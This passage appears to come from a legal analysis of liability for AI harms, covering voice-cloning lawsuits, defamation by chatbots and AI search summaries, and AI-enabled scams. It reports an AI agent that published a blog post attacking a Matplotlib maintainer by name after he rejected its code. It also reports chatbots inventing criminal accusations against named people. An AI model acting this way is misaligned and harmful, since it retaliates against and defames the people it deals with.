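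The actors' fraud claim also failed, even though fraud seems the natural claim against a buyer who lies about its plans. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim lost because of the lie, excluding profits the victim might otherwise have made, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. New York courts also treat a false promise to follow a contract as a breach of that contract rather than as fraud, and the actors' contract claim went ahead.

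The actors had a much stronger claim under Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. Lovo argued that living people had no protection against digital replicas because New York had extended its law to replicas in 2021 only for dead people. Oetken disagreed because the state's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a portrait, so the legislature had no reason to add living people. He saw no basis for reading "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and he did not think that giving the clones invented names excused Lovo.

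Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. Claims under section 51 expire after one year, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had been using at least one of the voices publicly since 2020. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Lovo's software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, so Oetken let the claims proceed. If other courts agree, people who take years to discover a clone will still be able to sue as long as someone is generating new speech with it.

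A claim under state consumer protection law also survived, because Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken wrote that subscribers could themselves be liable under sections 50 and 51, so they had received less than they paid for. Businesses that buy AI narration therefore have a reason to ask where the voice came from.

Lovo could have avoided most of this at little cost. It conceded that it had not bought the extra commercial and broadcast rights that Fiverr offers for voice recordings. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the case a reminder of the hazards of "not contracting properly with people you don't employ". Lehrman says he would have refused if he had known the truth, but Lovo could then have looked for an actor who agreed. Even weak liability ought to encourage such cheap precautions.

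### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo moved to dismiss again, and Oetken scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026. On May 27, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns and divides the money among its creditors. According to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), the filing automatically stops anyone from continuing a lawsuit against the company or collecting a judgment from it. Oetken paused the case the next day.

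Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo's bankruptcy petition listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. The liabilities are too low to include much for the actors' claims. Paying them would leave $227,436 for everyone whose voice Lovo misused, before trustee and legal fees. Lovo advertised that it had built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 of those speakers had valid claims, an equal split would give each at most $227, less than Lovo paid Sage for her recordings.

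The actors may not get even that. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* says that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, so ordinary creditors should expect little or nothing. The actors can file a claim with the bankruptcy court or ask it to let their suit continue, though continuing would mainly be worthwhile if Lovo had insurance. They could also try to sue individuals who personally took part, such as the co-founder. Lovo's subscribers are possible defendants too, but they are scattered, and the one-year limit may protect those who stopped using the voices long ago.

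Lovo's assets were very close to those of the judgment-proof voice company in the economic model, which had $250,000 and for which no precaution costing more than that was worth buying. The founder of another small cloning company could reasonably conclude that the worst outcome of a lawsuit is losing the company. That loss still matters to founders and investors, and it may be enough to make them write honest contracts, but it's unlikely to make them pay for expensive precautions. The *Miami Herald* blames the lawsuit for Lovo's collapse, but a company with so few assets may have been failing anyway.

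The 2025 ruling should matter more to companies that can't escape a judgment through bankruptcy. In *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami expect it to be an important precedent for AI systems that replicate part of someone's identity. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and after two years of litigation no court had decided whether Lovo broke the law.

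### Suits against larger companies

David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, is suing Google, which could easily pay him damages. Its NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI hosts, and Greene believes the male host has his voice. He learned about the resemblance from journalists and users, according to the federal court's order in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). His complaint of January 23, 2026, *Greene v. Google* (2026), relies on California's publicity statute, the judge-made right of publicity, unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

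Google says that the voice belongs to a professional actor it paid. Greene's side cites a forensic analysis that reported 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. That is weak evidence by itself. If Google is right about the actor, both of Greene's claims would be harder to win under *Midler*. The statute covers only his actual voice, and the judge-made claim requires proof that Google deliberately imitated him. Hiring an actor who happens to sound similar would not be enough.

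Google moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law displaced Greene's claims. Judge Breyer sent it back to state court in July 2026 because the claims concerned how the product sounded, not what Google had used to train it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Google suffers another legal setback*, 2026). In October, a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, the state equivalent of a motion to dismiss, so the case can proceed to the evidence (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). If Google kept the actor's contract and recordings, they could be its best defense. Suits like this one give developers a reason to document where their voices come from, at least when the sources are legitimate.

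Other plaintiffs object to companies training AI on their voices. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes suits accusing nine technology companies of using people's recordings without consent. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked federal judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss suits by book narrators and others. The right of publicity is a poor fit for such claims if the finished system doesn't sound like anyone in particular, because listeners can't recognize anyone's identity in it.

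A company can also use someone's identity without imitating their voice or appearance. In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that offered feedback under the names of journalists, authors and editors. One of them, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, sued Grammarly's owner in March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), alleges that the company used hundreds of people's names and identities for profit. Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) reports that she learned from another journalist's coverage that her name was being used. The suit is a proposed class action in the federal court that heard the Lovo case.

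Grammarly's owner announced that it would disable the feature and give experts more control over how the tool represents them. Deterrence is supposed to produce this kind of change. But ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent* reports that the announcement followed a journalist's report, so embarrassment may have influenced the company as much as the fear of damages. The feature had also been running for about seven months before most of the named people reportedly found out. Publicity law did not prompt the company to ask their permission before the launch.

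Grammarly's owner chose the names itself, but responsibility is harder to assign when a user chooses whom to imitate. Jason Isbell and several other musicians sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator, in federal court in Massachusetts. They say that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. *Your voice is not a genre* (Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports Suno's response that a prompt is the user's act and that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres. The musicians filed an amended complaint on November 24, 2026, adding 16 more musical acts. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because it addressed the old complaint. Suno can make the same arguments again, and no judge has yet ruled on them.

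Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users swap their faces onto pictures of celebrities. In September 2023, California judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss his publicity claim, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. Users chose whose picture to alter, but the app's maker supplied the pictures and made money from them. The case is therefore a better guide to apps with a built-in library of celebrities than to tools that accept any recording a user uploads.

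### Where the right of publicity runs out

The right of publicity mostly covers commercial uses. If a man clones his former wife's voice and sends the recordings to her friends, he has hurt her without advertising or selling anything, so she would need another claim, such as defamation. Victims of sexual deepfakes, including those that users made with the chatbot Grok, often need another claim too, as do people who lose money to a scammer using a relative's cloned voice.

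The rules for speech about public matters exclude more cases. Oetken noted that New York's sections 50 and 51 do not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, though Lovo did not raise that defense. According to the *Miami Herald*, someone used a clone of the British broadcaster David Attenborough's voice to read partisan bulletins about American news. A court might treat the bulletins as political speech even if the channel that ran them earned money from them. That argument, the channel's best, would be weaker if the channel led listeners to believe that Attenborough was really speaking, since the public has little interest in being deceived about that.

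Courts usually protect parody, and California also protects work that transforms a person's likeness into something new. In 2001 the state's supreme court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because the drawing added too little of the artist's own expression. Two years later the same court ruled for a comic-book publisher that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains. A voice clone that reads whatever a customer types seems much closer to the T-shirt, because its value lies in how exactly it reproduces the person's voice, even though the customer may write something original.

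The result can also depend on which state's law applies, as the law firm Fredrikson warns in its summary of the Lovo case. New York has no judge-made right of publicity, so Oetken dismissed the actors' claims for unjust enrichment and conversion, saying the statute displaced them. California has both a statute and a judge-made right, but under *Midler* the judge-made right protects only well-known voices against imitation. New York law may therefore be better for an unknown actor and California law for a famous singer.

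People whose identities have little market value have the most trouble getting useful remedies. Sage's recordings sold for $400, and a license for an ordinary person's voice might be worth nothing. California's statute guarantees at least $750, but it makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which would deter many people with small claims. Class actions help, but even if 500 experts each won the minimum from Grammarly's owner, the $375,000 total would be small for a large software company.

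Defendants have argued that plaintiffs cannot get even these minimum payments. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022), a woman sued ZoomInfo for using her persona without permission. ZoomInfo argued that its use was newsworthy and that she could not get statutory damages, but the judge denied its motion to dismiss.

A court order to take down a clone may be worth more to an ordinary person than money, if it comes in time. A Japanese voice actor asked a Tokyo court to make TikTok's operator remove more than 180 videos that used a clone of his voice. In September 2026 the court recognized that publicity rights can protect a voice, which the Tokyo Ticker says was a first for Japan. But the actor lost because the videos had already disappeared. The account that posted them had attracted more than 200,000 followers, and he received no compensation for the harm the videos had done.

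### Which replica laws reach the toolmaker

Several legislatures have written rules specifically for digital replicas. For deterrence, the most important difference among these rules is whether they cover only the person who publishes a replica or also the company whose software made it. Covering the company matters because a user who posts a fake recording may be anonymous and poor, while the company is easier to find and can take precautions that affect every user.

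Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, defines a person's voice to include a simulation of it, so it covers imitations that California's statute did not cover in Midler. The act makes people liable for publishing a voice or likeness when they know they have no permission, even outside advertising. Its rule for toolmakers applies only to tools made mainly to produce unauthorized replicas, so a general cloning tool with many lawful customers may not be covered.

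New York's 2021 amendment and a California law that took effect in 2025 cover replicas of dead performers and personalities. The California law applies to films and sound recordings as well as advertising, and it sets minimum damages of $10,000. Another new California law voids vague contract clauses that allow a company to replace living performers with replicas, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. None of these laws has a separate rule for companies that make replica tools, so such a company is liable only if it does what the law forbids a publisher or employer to do.

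The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. It would protect everyone, not just celebrities, and would let victims claim fixed damages instead of proving what they lost. It would also cover products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people. Online platforms could avoid liability by removing replicas after receiving notice. The Danish government proposed a similar right in 2025 through an amendment to its copyright law, with exceptions for satire and parody. The Danish proposal covers making realistic imitations available to the public, so it targets people who share replicas, not those who build the software.

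| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Does it reach the publisher? | Does it reach the toolmaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people | Yes, in advertising or trade | Only if the toolmaker itself uses the person's identity commercially |
| California publicity statute | Living people | Yes, in advertising or products | Only if the toolmaker itself uses the person's identity commercially |
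| New York and California replica laws for the dead | Dead performers and personalities | Yes, for the uses each law lists | No separate rule |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Living and dead people | Yes, if the publisher knows the use is unauthorized | Yes, if unauthorized replicas are the tool's primary purpose or function |
| NO FAKES bill (2025) | Living and dead people | Yes | Yes, if the designer built it mainly for unauthorized replicas of identified people |
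| Danish proposal (2025) | Living and dead people | Yes | No separate rule |

Lovo could be sued under New York's older law because it chose particular actors, cloned their voices, and advertised and sold the clones itself. A company that only lets customers upload a recording and clone the voice on it would have a stronger defense under that law, and probably under the tests in Tennessee's act and the NO FAKES bill, as long as it has plenty of legitimate customers. Yet its tool could be used to clone anyone, not just the people in a catalog like Lovo's. These laws may therefore discourage companies from offering unauthorized voices themselves but give them little reason to check the voices their customers upload.

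## Court decisions on false statements generated by AI

A chatbot can harm someone without imitating them, for example by inventing a criminal record for them, and the natural claim is then defamation. Falsity is usually easy to prove because AI companies rarely argue that the invented statement was true. The other elements (communication to another person, fault and damage) have been harder to prove. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* reports that by November 2025 plaintiffs had filed at least six such cases in the United States, and that none appeared to have reached a jury.

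### Whether readers take a chatbot's answer as fact

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought one of the first cases. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced warnings that it could not open the complaint he had linked to and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl asked repeatedly and got a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

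Riehl had unusually strong reasons to doubt ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, which badly weakened Walters's case. He sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the real complaint, and knew from experience that ChatGPT produced what he called "flat-out fictional responses". Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia gave OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, which the law firm Haynes Boone sets out. First, she held that the answer did not defame Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. She relied on the warnings in the conversation and in OpenAI's terms of use, and on what Riehl already knew. She also noted that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

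This ground matters for deterrence because a disclaimer costs almost nothing. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to prevent liability. Developers would then have no reason to spend money on accuracy to avoid defamation claims. But Cason's ruling depended on an unusually well-informed reader, and it doesn't bind other courts.

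A false statement about Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, reached much more typical readers. In late 2024 the company's sales staff noticed that an unusual number of customers were canceling contracts. The customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. They plainly took this as fact, since they canceled because of it, but the attorney general had never sued the company. The claim came from an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and places above the ordinary search results. It appeared next to links to sources, which made it look reliable, though Wolf River's complaint alleges that those sources did not support it.

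Other courts may not require that the reader believed the statement. In *Starbuck v. Google*, a Delaware judge found that her state's law has no such requirement (Adams, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers at that early stage because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

### Whether anyone else received the statement

Plaintiffs can struggle to prove that anyone else read a false answer, because chatbot conversations are private and plaintiffs often discover the answer by asking the question themselves.

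Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 answers that its AI products gave between August and October of that year. Among other things, the answers stated that he had been accused of raping a minor and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the answers or in what circumstances, but it did not argue that any of the statements were true.

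Starbuck described two people, whom he did not name, who had asked him about false claims from Google's AI. He also relied on output from the AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck had argued at length that the AI was unreliable, yet wanted the court to trust it on this point.

Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026. Delaware courts ask at this stage whether a claim is possible, a lower standard than federal courts use. She thought it possible that Google's AI kept track of its users and had reported the number correctly.

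The count of users is weak evidence because the language model could easily have invented it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that language models write by predicting the next word and may invent facts when they lack reliable information. But the case can now move to discovery, where Starbuck can ask Google for records of its products' responses to other people. Adams warned that Starbuck may struggle to prove that anyone received the statements.

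### What the false statement cost the plaintiff

Cason also ruled against Walters for lack of damage. Walters admitted that ChatGPT's answer had not harmed him, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume damage to reputation without proof, but Walters's admission rebutted that presumption. To rely on it, he would also have needed to prove actual malice, because the statement concerned a public matter.

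Wolf River has far better evidence. Its complaint lists $388,000 in canceled contracts. In letters to Google, the company put its lost sales for 2024 at nearly $25 million and its total damages at no less than $110 million, according to The Star. The total is more than 280 times the value of the canceled contracts, so much of the case will depend on showing that the AI Overview drove away customers who never signed. Wolf River's chief executive says that competitors have repeated the false claim to potential customers, which would help explain a larger loss.

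No court has decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. Wolf River sued in Minnesota state court in March 2025, the case moved to federal court, and the federal court sent it back in January 2026.

Starbuck alleges emotional distress, including fear that someone will attack him or his family because of the false accusations. Adams held that this was enough for the case to continue, even if Tennessee law applies and requires proof of damage. Her ruling could help ordinary people, who may suffer badly from a false accusation without losing any contracts. But it would probably be hard to persuade a lawyer to sue Google over distress alone, unless the accusation was as serious as those against Starbuck.

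### Whose state of mind counts

Fault is the hardest element to apply to AI, because usually no one at the company has seen a chatbot's false accusation before the user does. When a newspaper prints one, the plaintiff can ask what the reporter and editor knew. Wolf River probably has to prove only negligence, while Walters and Starbuck, as public figures, have to prove actual malice.

The model is not a legal person, and the user who typed the question may have wanted a truthful answer, so the remaining candidates for actual malice are the people who built and run the system. Under existing law, a plaintiff suing an organization must show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. It isn't enough that the organization as a whole had the relevant information. Adams applied this rule to Google but did not decide who those people were. She noted that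 creating and managing AI tools is a team effort, and that the responsible people might even include the legal department.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If this were true, he would have direct evidence of malice. Adams called the allegation sensational but refused to disregard it before discovery. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own design and had described it accurately.

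A chatbot's account of its own design deserves very little weight at trial. Its output is not firsthand evidence of what the engineers intended, and it can fabricate a confession just as it can fabricate a criminal conviction. Google also suspects that manipulative prompts produced the confession in this case. To win, Starbuck would need something like an internal email showing that employees had set out to harm him, and he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams had other reasons to let the case continue, including the warnings Starbuck says he sent. But if a confession alone were enough, a public figure could keep prompting a chatbot until it produced one, then use it to put a company through expensive discovery.

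### Fault in the design

A court could look for fault in how people designed the system, before it wrote anything about the plaintiff. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been.

The judge objected only to this particular argument, and a better one might have worked. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce false answers were "industry-leading", and Walters called no one to dispute this. A better-prepared plaintiff would propose a specific precaution, such as requiring a source before the system accuses a named person of a crime, and could then show how many false accusations it would prevent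 and what it would cost, the comparison the Hand formula requires.

The think tank AEI (2025) argues that Cason's ruling encourages companies to warn users and try to reduce errors. That is partly right, since OpenAI's work on accuracy helped it win. But according to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by, so it gains little legal protection by doing more.

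Arguments about a model's design help public figures even less, because they must prove actual malice about the particular statement. An engineer may know that a model gets many answers wrong without knowing what it will write about Mark Walters. Cason also treated OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors as evidence against actual malice. Unless Starbuck can prove deliberate bias, he will probably have to rely on what Google did after he complained.

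### Fault after notice

A complaint informs someone at the company of the false statement, but Quinn Emanuel notes that courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. A newspaper that honestly prints a mistake does not acquire actual malice by learning the truth a week later. A chatbot, however, writes a new answer every time someone asks. If it repeats the false statement after the complaint, the company is publishing it again despite the warning. The judge in the Lovo case reasoned similarly when he treated newly generated voice clips as new publications.

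Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from his lawyers on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements in the case came after those letters. Google says most of his claims date from 2023 and that it dealt with them at the time. Starbuck also complained to Meta before suing it, but Meta settled before a court ruled.

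How much the letters help Starbuck could depend on their contents. A letter saying that he was not at the Capitol riot on January 6, 2021 would give Google good reason to correct that claim, but would not notify Google that a story about a shooting was also false. Neither side gave Adams the letters, so she assumed in Starbuck's favor that they might have covered all 22 statements and reached the right people.

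Wolf River has a simpler argument because it is complaining about one false claim and faces the lower standard of fault. Before suing, it tried Google's correction tools without success. Google says it acted quickly once it learned of the problem. But in November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a Google search still produced an answer saying that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.

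Liability after notice would give companies a good reason to handle complaints competently. Checking one accusation about one company takes little work, and a court can easily tell whether anyone did it. But this kind of liability does little to prevent the first false answer, and victims can't complain about answers they never hear of. Wolf River found out only after customers had left. People who really were convicted of crimes may also complain about true answers, and companies may block those answers rather than investigate.

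### The Munich ruling

A German court avoided the problem of fault almost entirely. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered complaints and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

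The publisher and a related company sent Google a warning letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on February 10. Google asked for more information on February 24, and later overviews distinguished the publisher from the dubious company.

On May 28, the regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). It held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google's AI had organized the answer in its own words and made claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages, and because only Google could influence the algorithms.

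German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interferers when someone's rights are unlawfully violated, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. A direct interferer causes the harm itself. An indirect interferer, such as an ordinary search engine that links to someone else's false statement, is liable only after receiving notice of an obvious violation. German courts gave search engines this protection because people could not navigate the internet without them. The Munich court called Google a direct interferer and reasoned that people do not similarly need AI Overviews, since ordinary links already let them find information.

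Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The Munich court replied that people can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and that an AI Overview is also complete in itself. It added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is close to the opposite of Cason's reasoning, although her case concerned one unusually skeptical reader rather than ordinary users.

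The court also worried that victims would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

German law made the case easier for the publisher in other ways as well:

- A court can order someone to stop an interference without finding any fault. The publisher asked for an order of this kind and not for damages, which generally do require fault in Germany.
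- Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. American plaintiffs usually have to prove falsity when a statement concerns a public matter.
- The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because the overview came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that such statements have no free speech protection, but the court did accept that Google could invoke the right.

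The ruling therefore doesn't help an American court decide whose state of mind counts, but it does suggest a precaution that an American plaintiff could propose. According to the ruling, Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. If Wolf River is right that the sources did not support the claim about the attorney general, this check might have caught it. The check would have been less useful for Walters, because the false accusation against him came from a chatbot that could not open the relevant document.

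An order to stop does not make Google pay for the harm already done, but the threat of fines gives it a reason to prevent the same claims from appearing again. Google had argued that no order was necessary because the overview had changed. The court disagreed because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again and had not promised to pay a penalty if they did.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), and no appeal decision has been reported. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, though the Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court. That conclusion may be premature, because four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial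 communication, reasoning that users understand that they come from other websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so both rulings could stand, but the two courts disagree about how users understand the summaries.

### When a person or an AI agent publishes the statement

Fault is a more familiar question when a person decides to publish what an AI system wrote. A journalist who copies a false accusation from ChatGPT into a newspaper article can be asked under oath what they did to check it. Quinn Emanuel adds that the prompts and answers may show whether the person had reason to doubt the accusation. AEI therefore expects a plaintiff to have a better chance against the newspaper than against the AI company.

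Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, sued Microsoft and an Indian news site in Ireland in early 2024. The site had used a chatbot to produce an article about a broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct, and had published it with a photograph of Fanning, who faced no such charge. Microsoft then distributed the article on its MSN website. A coach in Tennessee also sued in 2026 over AI-written content. In such cases, a plaintiff who can identify a human publisher doesn't have to attribute knowledge to the AI model. But a lawsuit against only the publisher does little to deter the model's developer.

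Fault is clearest when someone uses AI to deceive on purpose. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, a high school principal in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had faked it with AI, and he later received a four-month jail sentence in a plea deal. Someone who fabricates a recording knows that it is false, so even a public figure could prove actual malice. Collecting damages from a school employee can be difficult, but the defendants in Eiswert's lawsuit included the school system, which is much better able to pay.

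In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh had no obvious person to sue. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh does not appear to have sued anyone.

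A defamation claim over the post would be difficult even if Shambaugh knew the operator's name. American defamation law generally does not cover opinion, and calling someone prejudiced or insecure is often opinion, so he would need to find a false statement of fact. He would also have to prove that the operator was at fault. An operator who told the agent to attack him would be in much the same position as a human author. One who let it publish without review might be negligent, particularly after seeing it behave aggressively. Leaving the post up after learning that it was false would be another ground for finding fault. The operator could have prevented the episode by requiring approval before the agent published anything about a real person, but an anonymous operator has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

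## Claims over scams and misleading statements made with AI

Suppose a scammer uses AI to clone a woman's voice, then calls her mother in that voice, crying and asking for $9,000 for bail. The mother sends the money, then learns that her daughter was at work all day.

The call fits the elements of fraud well. The caller knowingly made a false statement in the daughter's voice to get the woman to act on it, and the woman lost $9,000 because she did. The only element open to argument is whether she was justified in believing the voice, and most people would think she was. An employee who wires company money to a fake chief executive has a weaker case if company rules required calling back on a known number, but the scammer would have to appear in court to raise that argument.

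Scammers rarely pay damages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labor. The person who deceives the victim may therefore have no money, and the organizers are beyond the reach of an American judgment. In the economic model, the share of harms that leads to payment is close to zero, so larger damages would not help. To prevent these losses, tort law would have to impose liability on someone who can pay.

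### What the official loss figures cover

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. AI was involved in 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. The average loss per AI complaint was roughly $39,900, almost twice the overall average.

Calls like the one to the mother account for very little of these losses. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts losses from distress scams with cloned voices at just over $5 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A large loss is therefore more likely to involve, for example, a retiree who sees a fake video of a famous investor and joins a bogus trading group.

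The FBI acknowledges that its figures for AI-related fraud may be too low. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not know that AI was involved. For example, a mother who got a fake call from her daughter may later learn that her daughter didn't call, but assume that a person imitated her voice. The figures may also overstate the losses caused by AI, because some victims would have lost their money to an older kind of scam without it. The headline totals also leave out how much victims got back and who paid them, which would be more useful for judging deterrence.

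### Banks and payments the customer approved

The woman may well ask her bank for a refund first, because it has money and handled the transfer. Her rights depend on who initiated the transfer. Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

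She sent the money herself, and a transfer the customer initiates is authorized "whether they were tricked or not", according to Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*. Under the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, the transfer would count as unauthorized if the caller had instead tricked her into reading out a login code and used it to empty her account.

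The same lie can therefore cost the bank money if a scammer uses it to steal a password, but not if it persuades the customer to send the payment. This gives banks a much stronger reason to detect stolen passwords than to question a customer who suddenly sends $9,000 to a stranger. A bank could delay such payments, but this would also delay some real bail payments.

Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that states have adopted, to wire transfers. According to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer* (2025), Article 4A focuses on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. These procedures are meant to catch impostors, so they do little for a company whose real employee uses a real password to wire money to a scammer.

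New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank to try to bring consumers' online wires under the federal act. In January 2025 Judge Oetken, who also has the Lovo case, denied part of the bank's motion to dismiss. A federal appeals court heard arguments in April 2026, and the appeal was still pending in May. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reports that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's view that the act exempts wires. Even a win for James would mainly help people whose accounts a scammer broke into, and the mother authorized her payment herself.

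Customers who sue banks for ignoring warning signs can also lose early. In June 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by a Texas man who had fallen for a romance scam on social media. He claimed that Citibank had overlooked red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*).

Banks also protect themselves by contract. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible for every transfer request made in their name, even unauthorized ones, as long as the bank acts in good faith and follows the agreement. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, so it can't remove rights that a statute guarantees. In November 2026, Citibank added terms about customers' responsibility for AI agents that use its online services on their behalf.

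### Platforms that carried the advertisement

Victims of investment scams often first meet the scammer through an advertisement on social media. Platforms sell those advertisements and can afford damages, but Section 230 usually protects them from claims over content someone else provided. The main dispute is whether a platform loses that protection when its own AI helps make the advertisement.

The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest learned in 2019 that Facebook was running advertisements in which he seemed to endorse cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He complained repeatedly, wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in California in 2021. A state judge dismissed the complaint in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. Forrest amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

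Meta did worse there. Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software decided how the finished advertisements looked, partly with generative AI. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. He let Forrest's claims for negligence and for misuse of his likeness continue, and dismissed others, including one for failing to warn users. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that Pitts accepted a murky complaint that did not clearly explain what Meta's tools had added.

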